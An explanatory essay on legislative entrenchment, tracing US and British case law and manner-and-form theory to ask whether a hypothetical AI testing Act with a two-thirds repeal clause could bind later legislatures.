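# Legislative entrenchment: whether one legislature can bind its successors, and what that means for AI oversight

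## What it means to bind a later legislature

Legislative entrenchment is a legislature's attempt to make one of its laws harder for later legislatures to repeal or amend than an ordinary law. A majority that has won a difficult vote usually wants the result to outlast it. According to the UK Parliament's *Parliament's authority*, however, "no Parliament can pass laws that future Parliaments cannot change", and American courts hold legislatures to much the same rule. Yet some statutes survive for generations despite determined opposition, mostly without any clause that forbids repeal. How they survive now matters to people who want governments to supervise advanced AI and worry that a law passed this year could be repealed after the next election.

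### How legislatures make and unmake statutes

A statute is a law that a legislature passes by its ordinary procedure. In the United States, a bill becomes a statute when majorities of the House of Representatives and the Senate pass it and the president signs it. If the president vetoes the bill, two thirds of each house can still enact it. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down an arrangement that let one house of Congress act alone. It held that legislative action requires "passage by a majority of both Houses and presentment to the President" (reprinted in Ballotpedia's *Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) v. Chadha*). In Britain, the House of Commons and the House of Lords normally both pass a bill, and the monarch assents.

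Congress must enact a new law to change an existing one, as the Congressional Research Service (2015) explains in *Enrollment of Legislation*, and repeal follows the same procedure. Until then the law stays in force, unless it has a sunset clause, which sets a date on which it lapses. Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, a prominent defence of entrenchment, describe this default as a compromise between flexibility and stability. Government would be unstable if every statute lapsed at the end of the legislative term, and too rigid if nobody could repeal a statute.

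A repealing statute may name the law it abolishes. It may also just contradict that law, in which case courts apply the later statute, and lawyers speak of implied repeal. Young (2023), in *Constitutional entrenchment and parliamentary sovereignty*, gives a plain example. One Act of Parliament gives women a right to equal pay. A later Act sets higher pay for male firefighters than for female ones and never mentions the earlier Act. British courts would apply the later Act, and the men would earn more. (They make an exception for a few Acts that they regard as constitutional, where they look for clear words before they let a later Act prevail.)

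A constitution differs from a statute mainly in how hard it is to change. Amending the US Constitution usually requires the approval of two thirds of both houses of Congress and then three quarters of the states. No American statute has that protection. Vermeule points out in a review of *A Republic of Statutes* that Congress could repeal even the Voting Rights Act with the same procedure and majorities it needed to pass it. Britain has no higher tier of law like the US Constitution. In the traditional view, as Young describes it, all Acts of Parliament rank equally.

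### Formal and functional entrenchment

Formal entrenchment uses a legal rule to make a law harder to repeal, such as a clause requiring a two-thirds vote or a referendum. Functional entrenchment works through politics, money or institutions, while the law stays open to repeal by an ordinary vote. The distinction comes from *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015), whose leading example of functional entrenchment is Social Security, the US public pension programme. Congress could abolish it by an ordinary vote, but President Franklin Roosevelt boasted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it, and so far he has been right. The usual explanation is that the programme created a large group of people who would lose benefits if it were scrapped, and they have defeated attacks on it.

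A law can last a long time without being entrenched. Laws against murder are very old, but nobody would call them entrenched, because any legislature would pass them again. Levinson and Sachs reserve the word for laws that survive even though a present majority would prefer something else, and they concede that Social Security might simply be popular. Anyone who wants to copy a durable law therefore has to work out first whether it lasted because of its design or because voters continued to like it.

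They also imagine a coalition that holds power briefly and wants strict climate rules to outlive it. The coalition could seek a constitutional amendment, pass a statute that purports to be unrepealable, or tilt election law so that it keeps winning. It could also create tradable emission permits, whose owners would lose money if the rules were repealed, and give wide powers to a sympathetic agency. To the coalition, these options are more or less interchangeable, but public law condemns the unrepealable statute and barely addresses the permits.

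A later legislature can also erode a law without repealing it, by cutting its money, staff, scope or enforcement. Posner and Vermeule give the example of a statute that bans bicycles from a park and can be repealed only by a two-thirds vote. A later majority could leave the ban in place but order the park police to concentrate on littering, or define "bicycle" as a two-wheeled vehicle built before 1900. They reply that judges regularly deal with evasion, as in tax cases, and can spot it here too. That seems right for the definition but less convincing for the police order, since every legislature sets enforcement priorities and a judge would struggle to say which ones amount to repeal.

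### The example Act and four kinds of binding

Suppose Congress passes an AI oversight law (the example Act) that creates a regulator to test powerful AI models before their developers release them. The Act's last clause allows repeal only by a two-thirds vote in each house.

A legislature can try to bind its successors in four ways: by forbidding repeal, requiring a special procedure for it, attaching unwelcome consequences to it, or making the law's effects irreversible. The example Act requires a special procedure. With every member voting, an ordinary bill needs 218 of 435 representatives and 51 of 100 senators, although the Senate's rules on ending debate often raise the practical number to 60. The clause raises the requirement for repeal to 290 representatives and 67 senators, so 34 senators could block repeal even if everyone else voted for it.

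The drafters could have gone further and forbidden repeal outright. Ohio's legislature once did something like this when it "permanently established" the town of Canfield as the seat of Mahoning County. A ban can also be temporary. *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy* (Doran, 2018) sets out the legal scholar Julian Eule's categories, which include clauses that block change for a fixed number of years or until a named event occurs.

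A legislature can make repeal expensive or politically difficult without claiming to limit its successor's legal powers. Daniel Fischel and Alan Sykes, whom Levinson and Sachs quote, warn that supporters of regulation could sign long contracts with private firms for expensive regulatory services, so that changing the policy would cost a lot. Under the example Act, the regulator might sign ten-year agreements with testing laboratories. How well this works depends on how much a later majority minds the expense or political difficulty. The Budget Control Act of 2011 capped federal spending for a decade and backed the caps with automatic cuts, so a Congress that wanted to spend more had to vote openly to relax them. Doran records that Congress did so in 2013, 2015 and 2018.

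Irreversible effects make repeal pointless. If the climate coalition drove polluting factories abroad, repealing its rules might not bring them back. An oversight law has few such effects. Any testing methods a regulator publishes stay public, but most of its work stops on the day it closes. The events the law is meant to prevent, however, can be irreversible. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and a model is software that people can easily copy. So even a short lapse in the example Act, unlike a lapse in a ban on bicycles, could do lasting damage if such a model came out during the gap.

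### When a simple majority repeals the Act

Suppose that after an election, the new Congress passes a one-line repeal of the example Act, by 52 votes to 48 in the Senate and a similar margin in the House, and the president signs it. The head of the regulator, who loses their job as a result, sues and cites the Act's last clause.

If that clause protects only the rest of the Act, Congress can repeal the clause by simple majority and then repeal everything else. A court might well read the one-line repeal as doing both at once, by implication. Posner and Vermeule show that drafters can close this gap by making the clause cover itself, so that repealing it also takes a two-thirds vote. The new majority then has no logical way around the clause, and the outcome depends on whether the legal system lets a legislature enact such a clause.

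The head of the regulator would very probably lose. In Britain, on the traditional understanding of parliamentary sovereignty, a later Parliament can always reverse the requirement. In the United States, the nearest precedent is the case about the Ohio county seat. The state legislature later moved the seat, and the Supreme Court upheld the move in 1879, reasoning that each later legislature has "the same power of repeal and modification which the former had of enactment".

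The court has since declined to enforce a much milder demand. When Congress changes a criminal penalty, an 1871 statute keeps the old one in force for earlier offences unless the new law expressly provides otherwise. In *Dorsey v. United States*, the US Supreme Court (2012) allowed a later Act to override that statute by implication. If Congress can't require its successors to use particular words, it is hard to see how it could require them to win sixteen more Senate votes.

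Some doubt remains, because Congress has hardly ever tried to entrench a statute in this way and the rule against it is largely untested. Posner and Vermeule think the rule is a mistake and that courts and scholars should drop it. But theirs is a minority view, and a drafter who relied on it would be taking a large risk.

The clause might still have some political value. The new majority has to override it in public, which Doran considers a modest obstacle. Opponents of repeal could say that Congress was breaking a promise about how it would treat a dangerous technology. A cautious majority might then prefer to leave the Act in place and cut the regulator's staff to a dozen people, which the two-thirds clause does not prevent.

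### Why advocates of AI oversight might want permanence

The argument for trying anyway is that an oversight law may be easier to pass before AI developers become economically indispensable than to defend afterwards. If so, supporters of oversight are as strong now as they will ever be, and they should use that strength to protect the law for when they are weaker.

The support for this hypothesis is suggestive at best. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that a society has the most freedom of choice when it first adopts a technology, before investment and habit fix the early decisions. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) applies the point to early congressional hearings on AI. Barnett rates company influence by itself as reversible but society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse once it sets in, and expects the two to make each other worse.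 The AI Now Institute, in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, says that AI companies called themselves "pro-regulation" throughout 2023 and changed their position later, as political power shifted. That change fits the hypothesis, but it fits equally well with companies simply following whoever governs.

There are also reasons to doubt that developers will become too powerful to regulate. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht describes how OpenAI gains from seeming indispensable, since its deals with other companies and foreign governments give many powerful parties a stake in its survival. But he doubts that this would win it a government bailout. The company employs few people, most of them in a state that doesn't decide elections. Other firms could take over many of its assets. And AI is unpopular, so a politician who rescued a developer might lose support. Leicht is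 writing about bailouts, which require the government to act, whereas weakening a regulator may only require it to do nothing. Still, AI's unpopularity is a problem for the timing argument, because if the public grows more hostile to AI as it spreads, a later legislature might want stronger oversight than today's would pass.

Entrenchment can protect bad laws as well as good ones. A majority friendly to developers could copy the last clause of the example Act into a statute that bans testing before release. Even a well-meant oversight law can become outdated, and in AI this may happen quickly. Suppose the example Act defines a "powerful" model by the amount of computation used to train it. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. At the slowest of those rates, three years after the Act passed, a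 developer could match the ability of a model that had only just met the definition with about one twenty-seventh of the computation. The new model would fall below the threshold, so the developer could release it without any test.

Congress would then have to amend the definition. If the last clause covers amendments as well as repeal, 34 senators can block the correction. If it covers only repeal, 51 senators can make the correction, but they can also raise the threshold so high that the Act applies to no model.

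## Can a sovereign parliament limit itself?

In Britain, the head of the regulator would lose because of parliamentary sovereignty, the doctrine that Parliament can make any law and that the courts must apply it. William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries* of the 1760s became the standard account of English law, argued that one Parliament cannot bind its successors. Parliament has absolute authority and acknowledges no superior, he reasoned, and an earlier Parliament that could bind it would be its superior. His example was a statute of 1495, which promised people who served the reigning king that no later Act would condemn them for treason. He thought a later Parliament could condemn them anyway.

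In 1885, A. V. Dicey gave the doctrine of parliamentary sovereignty its orthodox form, which holds that Parliament may make or unmake any law and that nobody may set its Acts aside. In *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution*, Dicey (1915) still called sovereignty "the dominant characteristic of our political institutions". But the power to make any law conflicts with the power to unmake any law if Parliament tries to make one that nobody can unmake. Either it succeeds and there is a law it can't repeal, or it fails and there is a law it can't make.

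### Slum clearance and implied repeal

In two cases about slum clearance, the courts held that a later Act had repealed the conflicting terms of an earlier one. An Act of 1919 set a scale of compensation for owners whose land public authorities took, and provided that inconsistent terms in other Acts would have no effect. The Housing Act 1925 then set less generous terms for slum property, but the owners claimed compensation on the 1919 scale.

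In *Vauxhall Estates Ltd v Liverpool Corporation* (1932), Mr Justice Avory said that no Act could stop a future Act from interfering with its provisions. The Court of Appeal agreed in *Ellen Street Estates v Minister of Health* (1934) and held that the compensation terms in the 1925 Act had impliedly repealed the scale in the 1919 Act.

Lord Justice Maugham went further and said that Parliament cannot "bind itself as to the form of subsequent legislation". The case didn't require him to decide that, since the 1919 Act had not demanded a referendum or a special majority. Critics such as the lawyer Ivor Jennings could therefore still argue that Parliament could commit itself to a procedure.

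### Wade and the source of Parliament's authority

Parliament might try to escape the rule against binding its successors by passing an Act that abolishes it. H. W. R. Wade argued in *The Basis of Legal Sovereignty* (1955) that this can't work. Statutes have legal force because judges follow a rule that Acts of Parliament are law. That rule can't get its own force from a statute, because judges would need some prior reason to obey the statute. Wade concluded that the rule rests on the political fact that the courts accept it. He pointed to the seventeenth century, when English courts enforced the laws of successive new regimes after the execution of Charles I. The courts changed the foundation of the legal system by switching their obedience, though no statute had authorised them to do so.

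Suppose Westminster had passed the example Act and a later Parliament repealed it by a simple majority. The two-thirds clause gets whatever authority it has from being enacted by Parliament, but Parliament also enacted the repeal, and did so more recently.

This shows that the clause can't establish its own authority, but it doesn't settle what the judge should do next. If the system rests on whatever judges accept, they could accept a Parliament that can limit itself, just as they have so far accepted one that can't.

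### Continuing and self-embracing sovereignty

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described both possibilities in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). A parliament with continuing sovereignty has full lawmaking power at every moment, so no earlier parliament can have taken any of it away. A parliament with self-embracing sovereignty has full power over everything, including its own power, so it can permanently give up some of that power.

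Hart compared these with two ideas of an omnipotent God, one who has the same powers at every moment and so can't reduce them, and one who can destroy his own omnipotence. The comparison draws on an old puzzle about whether an omnipotent being could make a stone too heavy for it to lift. Either way, there is something the being can't do, whether that is lifting the stone or making it.

The philosopher Peter Suber examines the legal version of this puzzle in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law* (1990). In a summary of the book, he starts from the naive idea that an omnipotent being can do any act at any time. No such being can exist, because the idea combines two conflicting powers. A being with self-embracing omnipotence can do any act, including acts that limit what it can do afterwards. A being with continuing omnipotence always keeps its full power, so it can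 never limit itself.

A parliament cannot consistently have both continuing sovereignty, which its predecessors cannot limit, and self-embracing sovereignty, which includes the power to bind its successors, but it could have either one. Blackstone's argument assumes that sovereignty must be continuing. If it were self-embracing, an earlier Parliament could have given up part of its power, leaving the present Parliament with less than Blackstone supposed. Hart suggested that the self-embracing kind might better deserve the name of sovereignty, since such a parliament could do more, at least once. He treated which kind a parliament has as a question of fact about which rule the legal system's officials accept. In Britain, he thought, they plainly accepted continuing sovereignty.

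Suber points out in *Self-Application* that a self-embracing power can turn itself into a continuing one, but a continuing power can't become self-embracing. To do so, it would need the ability to limit itself, which it lacks. So supporters of the example Act couldn't first pass a law that allows Parliament to bind itself and then use the new power. The change would have to come from the courts.

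### Ross's argument about self-amending rules

The Danish jurist Alf Ross did think that logic could settle a closely related question: whether a rule for changing the law can authorise its own replacement. His fullest statement of the argument appeared in 1969. Suppose the supreme amending clause of a constitution requires a two-thirds vote, and a legislature uses a two-thirds vote to replace it with a clause that requires a simple majority. Suber sets out the reasoning as an inference, which in this example runs as follows:

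1. An amendment is valid if and only if two thirds of the legislature approve it. (This is the old clause.)
2. Two thirds of the legislature have approved the new clause.
3. Therefore the new clause is valid, and an amendment is valid if and only if a simple majority approves it.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise. An amendment with 55 per cent support is invalid under the old clause and valid under the new one. A valid argument with consistent premises can't have a conclusion that contradicts a premise, so either the argument is invalid or its premises are inconsistent. Ross also held that a new law is valid only if it follows from existing law by a valid inference. On that view the new clause never becomes law, and because there is no higher rule for changing the old clause, nobody can change it.

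If this were right, Wade's conclusion would follow from logic alone. A parliament couldn't use its lawmaking power to alter the rule that confers that power, whatever judges accepted.

Hart relied on the natural reply that the two clauses are never in force at the same time. One expires as the other begins, so no official ever has to obey both. Ross answered that the new clause is supposed to get its authority from the old one, so the old clause must be a premise in the argument for the new one. Removing that premise partway through doesn't make the argument valid.

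Hart had a better answer to a second objection. Ross believed that a self-amending rule must refer to itself and that self-reference is meaningless. In "This very statement is false", the phrase "this very statement" stands for a sentence that contains the same phrase, and so on without end. Hart answered that a legal clause can refer to itself and still have meaning if it also refers to other things. "Nothing in this section shall be amended, including this section" has a definite meaning because the section has other contents. Suber records that Ross then narrowed his objection to sentences that refer only to themselves, so it no longer covered amending clauses.

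Ross proposed that an unwritten higher rule authorises changes to amending clauses, because he didn't want to conclude that these clauses last for ever. Suber objects that nobody enacted this higher rule and that it would itself be unchangeable, so the same problem applies to it.

Suber concedes the contradiction but denies that it matters. Forty-seven of the fifty American states have amended the amending clauses of their constitutions, and he found no court that had struck down such a change. He also argues that Ross's account of legal validity fails because it implies that no country has valid law. If every law needed an earlier law to authorise it, no legal system could have started.

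Suber bases legal validity on acceptance rather than inference. A rule is law if the people and officials of a legal system treat it as law, so a clause written to be unrepealable lasts only as long as they accept it. Suber concludes that law can contain paradoxes but not immutable rules. The argument shows that no clause can guarantee its own survival, but judges might still enforce an entrenching clause for centuries.

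### What British courts have accepted

If the answer depends on what judges accept, their decisions are the best evidence, and those since 1990 have been harder to reconcile with Dicey's doctrine.

In *Factortame*, Spanish-controlled companies challenged the Merchant Shipping Act 1988, which denied registration to their British fishing vessels although European Community law forbade discrimination by nationality. Under the European Communities Act 1972, any Act "passed or to be passed" took effect subject to Community law. On the reasoning in *Ellen Street*, the 1988 Act should have overridden the 1972 Act. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, instead gave priority to Community law, and in 1990 ordered the government not to apply the registration rules to the companies while the case continued.

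Lord Bridge treated the 1988 Act as if it contained a section preserving Community rights, and the government never argued that the Act had impliedly repealed part of the 1972 Act. He remarked that any limit on sovereignty that Parliament accepted in 1972 "was entirely voluntary". Wade thought this understated what had happened. In a 1996 article he called it a revolution, because the Parliament of 1972 had bound the Parliament of 1988. But the 1972 Parliament had only required later Parliaments to be clear if they wanted to override Community law. The court did not decide that Parliament had lost the power to do so deliberately. Lord Denning had said in 1979 that the courts should follow Parliament if it expressly repudiated the Treaty, and Parliament later repealed the 1972 Act by ordinary statute when Britain left the European Union.

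The 1972 clause was similar to the 1919 clause that failed in *Ellen Street*, in that both purported to control other Acts. Judges treated them differently because they attached more importance to the law behind the 1972 clause.

Lord Justice Laws, sitting in the Queen's Bench Division, turned that attitude into a general principle in *Thoburn v Sunderland City Council* (2002). Steven Thoburn, a greengrocer, sold bananas by the pound on scales that did not measure in metric units. Regulations made under the 1972 Act prohibited this, but the Weights and Measures Act 1985 had originally allowed traders to use pounds. His lawyer argued that the 1985 Act had impliedly repealed the 1972 Act's power to make the regulations. Laws first rejected this on the narrow ground that a power to amend later Acts does not contradict those Acts, so the 1985 Act had not repealed it.

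In case he was wrong about that, he also distinguished ordinary statutes from constitutional ones. A constitutional statute shapes the relationship between citizen and state "in some general, overarching manner", or enlarges or reduces fundamental constitutional rights. His examples included Magna Carta, the Bill of Rights 1689, the Human Rights Act 1998 and the 1972 Act itself. Parliament can repeal such a statute only with express words, or with words so specific that no other reading is plausible. A minister's statement in a debate can't substitute for those words.

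*A Tale of Two Supremacies* (2003), a case note on the decision, calls these remarks obiter dicta, so later courts need not follow them, but the official headnote includes them in what the court held. The category was new. *Constitutional Statutes* quotes the legal scholar Adam Tomkins, who said Laws had invented the expression, and Trevor Allan, who considered the proposal "a very modest change" to the rule on implied repeal.

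Allan's description seems right, because Laws left express repeal untouched. Laws also said that Parliament can't forbid implied repeal any more than it can forbid express repeal. Protection from implied repeal comes from the judges, who created the doctrine and can make exceptions to it, so a drafter can't secure that protection by writing "this is a constitutional statute" into a bill.

Three years later, some House of Lords judges hinted at limits on express words too. In *R (Jackson) v Attorney General* (2005), supporters of fox-hunting challenged the Hunting Act 2004, which the House of Commons had enacted without the consent of the upper house. The Parliament Act 1911 allowed this after a two-year delay. The Parliament Act 1949 cut the delay to one year, but the Commons had used the 1911 procedure to pass that Act without the upper house too. The challengers argued that the Commons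 could not use a limited power to enlarge that same power.

All nine judges upheld both Acts. In doing so, they accepted something very like the self-amendment that Ross thought impossible, without having to solve his paradox. They also rejected Wade's view that laws made under the 1911 procedure were a lesser, delegated kind of legislation.

Three of the judges made remarks that were not necessary to the decision. Lord Steyn said that if Parliament tried to abolish judicial review, the courts might have to consider whether even a sovereign Parliament could do so. Lord Hope said it was no longer right to regard Parliament's freedom to legislate as unqualified. Lady Hale suggested that courts might reject an attempt to put government action beyond their scrutiny. Lord Bingham, by contrast, restated the orthodox doctrine. No British court has since refused to apply an Act on the ground these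 three judges suggested. Their remarks also concern limits that judges might impose on Parliament, rather than limits set by an earlier Parliament.

The HS2 case of 2014 raised the possibility of a conflict between constitutional statutes. Opponents of a high-speed railway argued that European law required a court to examine whether Parliament had considered the project properly, but the Bill of Rights 1689 forbids courts to question proceedings in Parliament. The Supreme Court decided that European law did not require this, so there was no conflict to resolve. Lord Neuberger and Lord Mance nevertheless suggested that Parliament, in passing the 1972 Act, might not have authorised European law to override every fundamental principle of the constitution. If so, the Act did not give European law the complete priority that *Factortame* seemed to imply.

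In *Allister* (2023), the Supreme Court considered an actual conflict between statutes. The Acts of Union 1800 put the people of Ireland and Great Britain "on the same footing" in trade. The Northern Ireland Protocol, part of the agreement on leaving the European Union, treated goods in Northern Ireland differently. Section 7A of the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 gave the Protocol legal effect and made every other enactment subject to it. The challengers relied on *Thoburn* to argue that only express or specific words could displace a constitutional statute such as the Acts of Union.

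The UK Supreme Court unanimously held that section 7A prevailed, according to its *Press Summary* (2023). Parliament had answered the question expressly, so the debate about which statutes were constitutional was "academic". The Acts of Union stayed in force, but the Protocol modified them while it applied.

Commentators disagree about what remains of *Thoburn*. Majewski (2023), in *Re Allister*, reads the judgment as leaving no separate doctrine of constitutional statutes, only the general presumption that Parliament does not mean to violate fundamental rights. *The Northern Ireland Protocol in the Supreme Court* finds it difficult to draw broad conclusions, which is the safer reading because the court said it did not need to decide. The judgment does show how little a later Parliament has to do to override one of the founding laws of the United Kingdom. Section 7A doesn't name the Acts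 of Union, but it covers every enactment, and that was explicit enough.

Section 7A can also affect later Acts, as the 1972 clause did. Northern Ireland's Court of Appeal disapplied parts of a 2023 Act about the Troubles because they conflicted with the amended Protocol, now called the Windsor Framework. Solicitors Journal's *Dillon and others v Secretary of State for Northern Ireland* reports that the Supreme Court overturned that part of the ruling in May 2026.

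### The example Act at Westminster

Suppose Westminster has passed the example Act, and a later Parliament passes an Act to attract AI investment. The new Act lets a minister license any model for immediate release and doesn't mention testing. If the two Acts can't be reconciled, the later one ordinarily prevails, and a developer with a licence can skip the test. But if the courts regarded the example Act as constitutional, the duty to test would remain until Parliament removed it in clear terms.

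The courts probably wouldn't regard an AI testing Act as a constitutional statute. A law about testing commercial products before release looks more like the regulation of medicines than like the Human Rights Act. Its supporters would have a better case if it also restricted how the state could use AI against citizens, for instance in policing. They could copy the clause in the European Communities Act 1972 and make all future Acts subject to the testing duty, but judges honoured that clause for the sake of Community law and refused to honour a similar one about land compensation. Even if the courts did protect the Act, the government could get around this with one sentence giving a later investment Act priority over every other enactment. The protection would mainly stop repeals that were accidental or that ministers hoped nobody would notice.

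Constitutional status would not stop a one-line repeal that names the example Act, because that repeal is express. The remarks in *Jackson* would not stop it either, because closing a regulator leaves the courts' powers intact. They might matter if the same bill also barred the courts from reviewing a minister's decision to approve a model. Judges would probably read that bar as narrowly as its words allowed.

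The two-thirds clause is the only part of the Act where the orthodox answer is open to serious dispute. It changes the procedure for legislating but leaves Parliament free to legislate on any subject, and Hart thought British law had no clearly right answer to whether Parliament could make such a change.

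## Laws that set the terms of their own repeal

Ivor Jennings thought Parliament could make such a change. He argued that courts apply Acts of Parliament because a rule of common law requires it, and that Parliament can alter the common law, including the rule that defines an Act. Parliament could therefore enact that a bill to close the AI regulator becomes law only with a two-thirds vote. If a later majority passed the bill with 52 per cent, judges could refuse to apply it without defying Parliament, because Parliament, as the law then defined it, would not have acted. Under this theory, which lawyers call the manner and form theory, Parliament can still make any law but has to use the procedure currently in force.

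Oakley (2024), in *Does Content Count?*, a study of entrenchment in New Zealand, explains that supporters of this view ask what Parliament is rather than whether it can bind itself. Some rules must define Parliament before it can exercise any power. If 400 MPs met in a hotel and signed a document abolishing income tax, nobody would call it an Act or think that the rules about debates and royal assent had cost Parliament its sovereignty.

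But a procedure can be so demanding that it amounts to a ban. Michael Gordon, whose version of the theory Lakin reviews, holds that Parliament can change its legislative procedures in any way it chooses. On Gordon's view, Parliament could require all 650 MPs to vote for repeal. That would formally be a rule of procedure, but no repeal of a contested law would ever pass. A 90 per cent rule would have nearly the same effect, and there is no obvious point between 90 per cent and a bare majority at which the ban becomes a procedure. A supporter of the theory has to accept disguised bans or find a principle for rejecting some thresholds.

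Jeffrey Goldsworthy argues in *The "Manner and Form" Theory of Parliamentary Sovereignty* that requirements for special majorities inside the two houses are inconsistent with parliamentary sovereignty. He thinks a binding referendum requirement would also change the constitution if judges and other senior officials accepted it, because Parliament would then sometimes share its legislative power with the voters. Han-Ru Zhou argues instead, in *Revisiting the 'Manner and Form' Theory of Parliamentary Sovereignty* (2013), that manner and form conditions are compatible with sovereignty.

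The objection is stronger against some requirements than others. If a repealing Act must use particular words, like the "notwithstanding" formula in the Canadian Bill of Rights 1960, a determined majority can comply by adding one sentence. A compulsory delay makes the majority wait. A referendum can defeat a majority of legislators, but only if most of those voting side against them. A supermajority rule is worse, because it lets a minority keep a law that most legislators and most voters want to repeal. The example Act has a supermajority clause.

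### A referendum clause in New South Wales

The leading case concerned a referendum requirement in New South Wales. In 1929 the state's Parliament added section 7A to the Constitution Act, which it could normally amend like any other Act. A bill to abolish the Legislative Council, the state's upper house, could no longer be presented for royal assent until a majority of those voting in a referendum had approved it. The referendum had to take place at least two months after both houses had passed the bill. Subsection 6 applied the same condition to any bill repealing section 7A.

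Lawyers call this double entrenchment, because the clause protects itself as well as its main subject. A legislature can repeal a clause that does not protect itself, as Queensland's did in 1908. The state's constitution required a two-thirds vote to alter the upper house, but the requirement did not cover its own repeal, so the legislature repealed it. Justice Starke recalled this example in the High Court of Australia's *Attorney-General for the State of New South Wales v Trethowan* (1931).

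At the end of 1930 a new government in New South Wales, led by Jack Lang, wanted to repeal section 7A and abolish the Council. Both houses passed a bill for each purpose, and ministers intended to send the bills for assent without a referendum. Two members of the Council went to court to prevent this. The government's lawyers argued that no parliament can bind a later one. They accepted that section 7A would have been valid without subsection 6, since a later Parliament could then have repealed it.

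The government lost by four judges to one in the state's Full Court, according to *Fate of Upper House*, a newspaper report of the time on Papers Past. It lost by three to two in the High Court, then appealed to the Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal for much of the British Empire, and lost again.

In *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan* (1932), the Privy Council based its decision on section 5 of the Colonial Laws Validity Act 1865, a British statute about the powers of colonial legislatures. Section 5 gave each representative legislature full power to make laws about its own constitution, powers and procedure, provided that it passed them in whatever "manner and form" the law in force required. The Parliament of 1929 could therefore enact section 7A, which required a referendum for its own repeal. A bill repealing section 7A was also a law about the legislature's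 powers, so under the proviso it could not become a valid Act without a referendum, even if the Parliament of 1930 passed it and it received royal assent.

The New South Wales Parliament could bind its successor only because a superior parliament had ordered the state's legislature to follow its own procedural rules for as long as they stood. Justice Dixon, one of the majority in the High Court of Australia, reasoned that the doctrine of parliamentary sovereignty could not decide the case because the state's legislature owed its existence to statute. He added that section 5 let a legislature prescribe only how its successors made laws. Only Justice Rich also accepted that section 7A had made the electorate part of the legislature for this purpose, a view close to Jennings's idea of a redefined parliament.

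Dixon considered what would happen if Westminster passed a clause like section 7A. He thought that if the dispute reached British courts before royal assent, they would have to declare it unlawful to present the repeal bill without a referendum. If the monarch had already assented, the courts might have to ask whether the supreme legislative power had acted in the required way, but he did not say how they should answer.

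### How South Africa's government found its two thirds

South Africa is a harder case for anyone who attributes *Trethowan* to British control. The South Africa Act 1909, the British statute that founded the country's Parliament, protected the right of Coloured voters in the Cape (mostly people of mixed ancestry) to stay on the same electoral roll as white voters. Parliament could remove that right only by a two-thirds majority of both houses sitting together. By 1951 Britain had long since given up legislating for South Africa without its consent. The Nationalist government, which was building apartheid, moved these voters to a separate roll by ordinary majorities in each house sitting separately.

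On 20 March 1952 the five judges of the Appellate Division, South Africa's highest court, unanimously held the new Act invalid because Parliament had not followed the required procedure, as liberalism.co.za's *Constitutional Crisis (1951-1955)* records. According to the case summary *Minister of the Interior v Harris*, the court distinguished between what Parliament may do and what its constituent elements may do. For this purpose, two houses voting separately were not Parliament. The court applied Jennings's reasoning to a legislature that was no longer controlled by any outside body.

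The government first tried to bypass the judges with an Act that turned Parliament into a "High Court of Parliament" to decide such questions, but the Appellate Division held that this was only Parliament under another name. In 1955 the government turned to the Senate. The 1909 Act protected the Cape franchise and the clause that protected it, but an ordinary majority could still change the Senate's size. Papers Past's *South African Senate Bill*, a press report from that June, describes the enlargement as a means of removing Coloured voters from the common roll. The opposition feared that it would also entrench the Nationalists in the Senate for the next five years.

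The new Senate had 89 members, and the number of nominated members had doubled to 16, according to a copy of Wikipedia's account on Knowledge (XXG). With those seats the government could win two thirds of a joint sitting. Parliament then validated the voters law and repealed the protection, using the procedure the court had required. The Appellate Division, which the government had also enlarged, rejected a challenge in *Collins v Minister of the Interior*. The drafters of 1909 had relied on no government holding two thirds of the seats, but had let an ordinary majority create more seats.

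### A bribery conviction in Ceylon

The voters in *Harris* established a principle but then lost their rights. Mr Ranasinghe, whom a Bribery Tribunal in Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) had fined and sentenced to prison, did better. Ceylon's constitution gave an independent commission the power to appoint judicial officers. Any bill amending the constitution needed a certificate from the Speaker that two thirds of all members of the lower house had voted for it. In 1958 Parliament let the government choose the members of the new tribunals, but the bill had no such certificate.

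The Privy Council, in *The Bribery Commissioner v. Ranasinghe* (1964), held the appointments invalid and the conviction void. Lord Pearce said that a legislature, whether or not it is sovereign, cannot ignore the conditions for making law set by the instrument that gives it its power. The government argued that amendments to an earlier Bribery Act needed no certificate of a two-thirds majority because that Act had carried one. Pearce rejected this argument because it would let a bare majority rewrite the constitution by amending some harmless Act that had once passed with two thirds of the vote.

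He also answered the complaint that a threshold destroys sovereignty. He reasoned that a parliament does not lose its sovereignty when its members split evenly and an ordinary bill fails, so it does not lose it when they fail to reach two thirds. Parliament can still pass the amendment if enough members agree. This argument is too broad, because it would equally defend a rule requiring unanimity. It worked for Ceylon because the founding constitution set the threshold, so nobody had to explain how a temporary majority could have imposed it.

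The main reason to doubt that *Trethowan*, *Harris* and *Ranasinghe* apply at Westminster is that all three concerned legislatures that drew their powers from a higher legal document. Pearce remarked that the United Kingdom has no governing instrument that fixes the forms of lawmaking. Oakley makes a similar point about New Zealand, whose constitution is unwritten.

Even a constitution lasts only while people accept it. In 1972 Sri Lanka replaced the Ceylon constitution, which the Privy Council had enforced. A footnote in *Parliamentary Sovereignty and Written Constitutions in Comparative Perspective* (2023) cites a chapter by Asanga Welikala that describes the Ceylon constitution as Jennings's own failed experiment and its "procedural entrenchment" as the cause of the constitutional revolution that followed.

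### Regulators and the Australia Act

Australia kept the rule from *Trethowan* when it cut its remaining legal ties with Britain. Under section 6 of the Australia Act 1986, a state law about the constitution, powers or procedure of the state's Parliament has no effect unless Parliament makes it in the manner and form required by state law.

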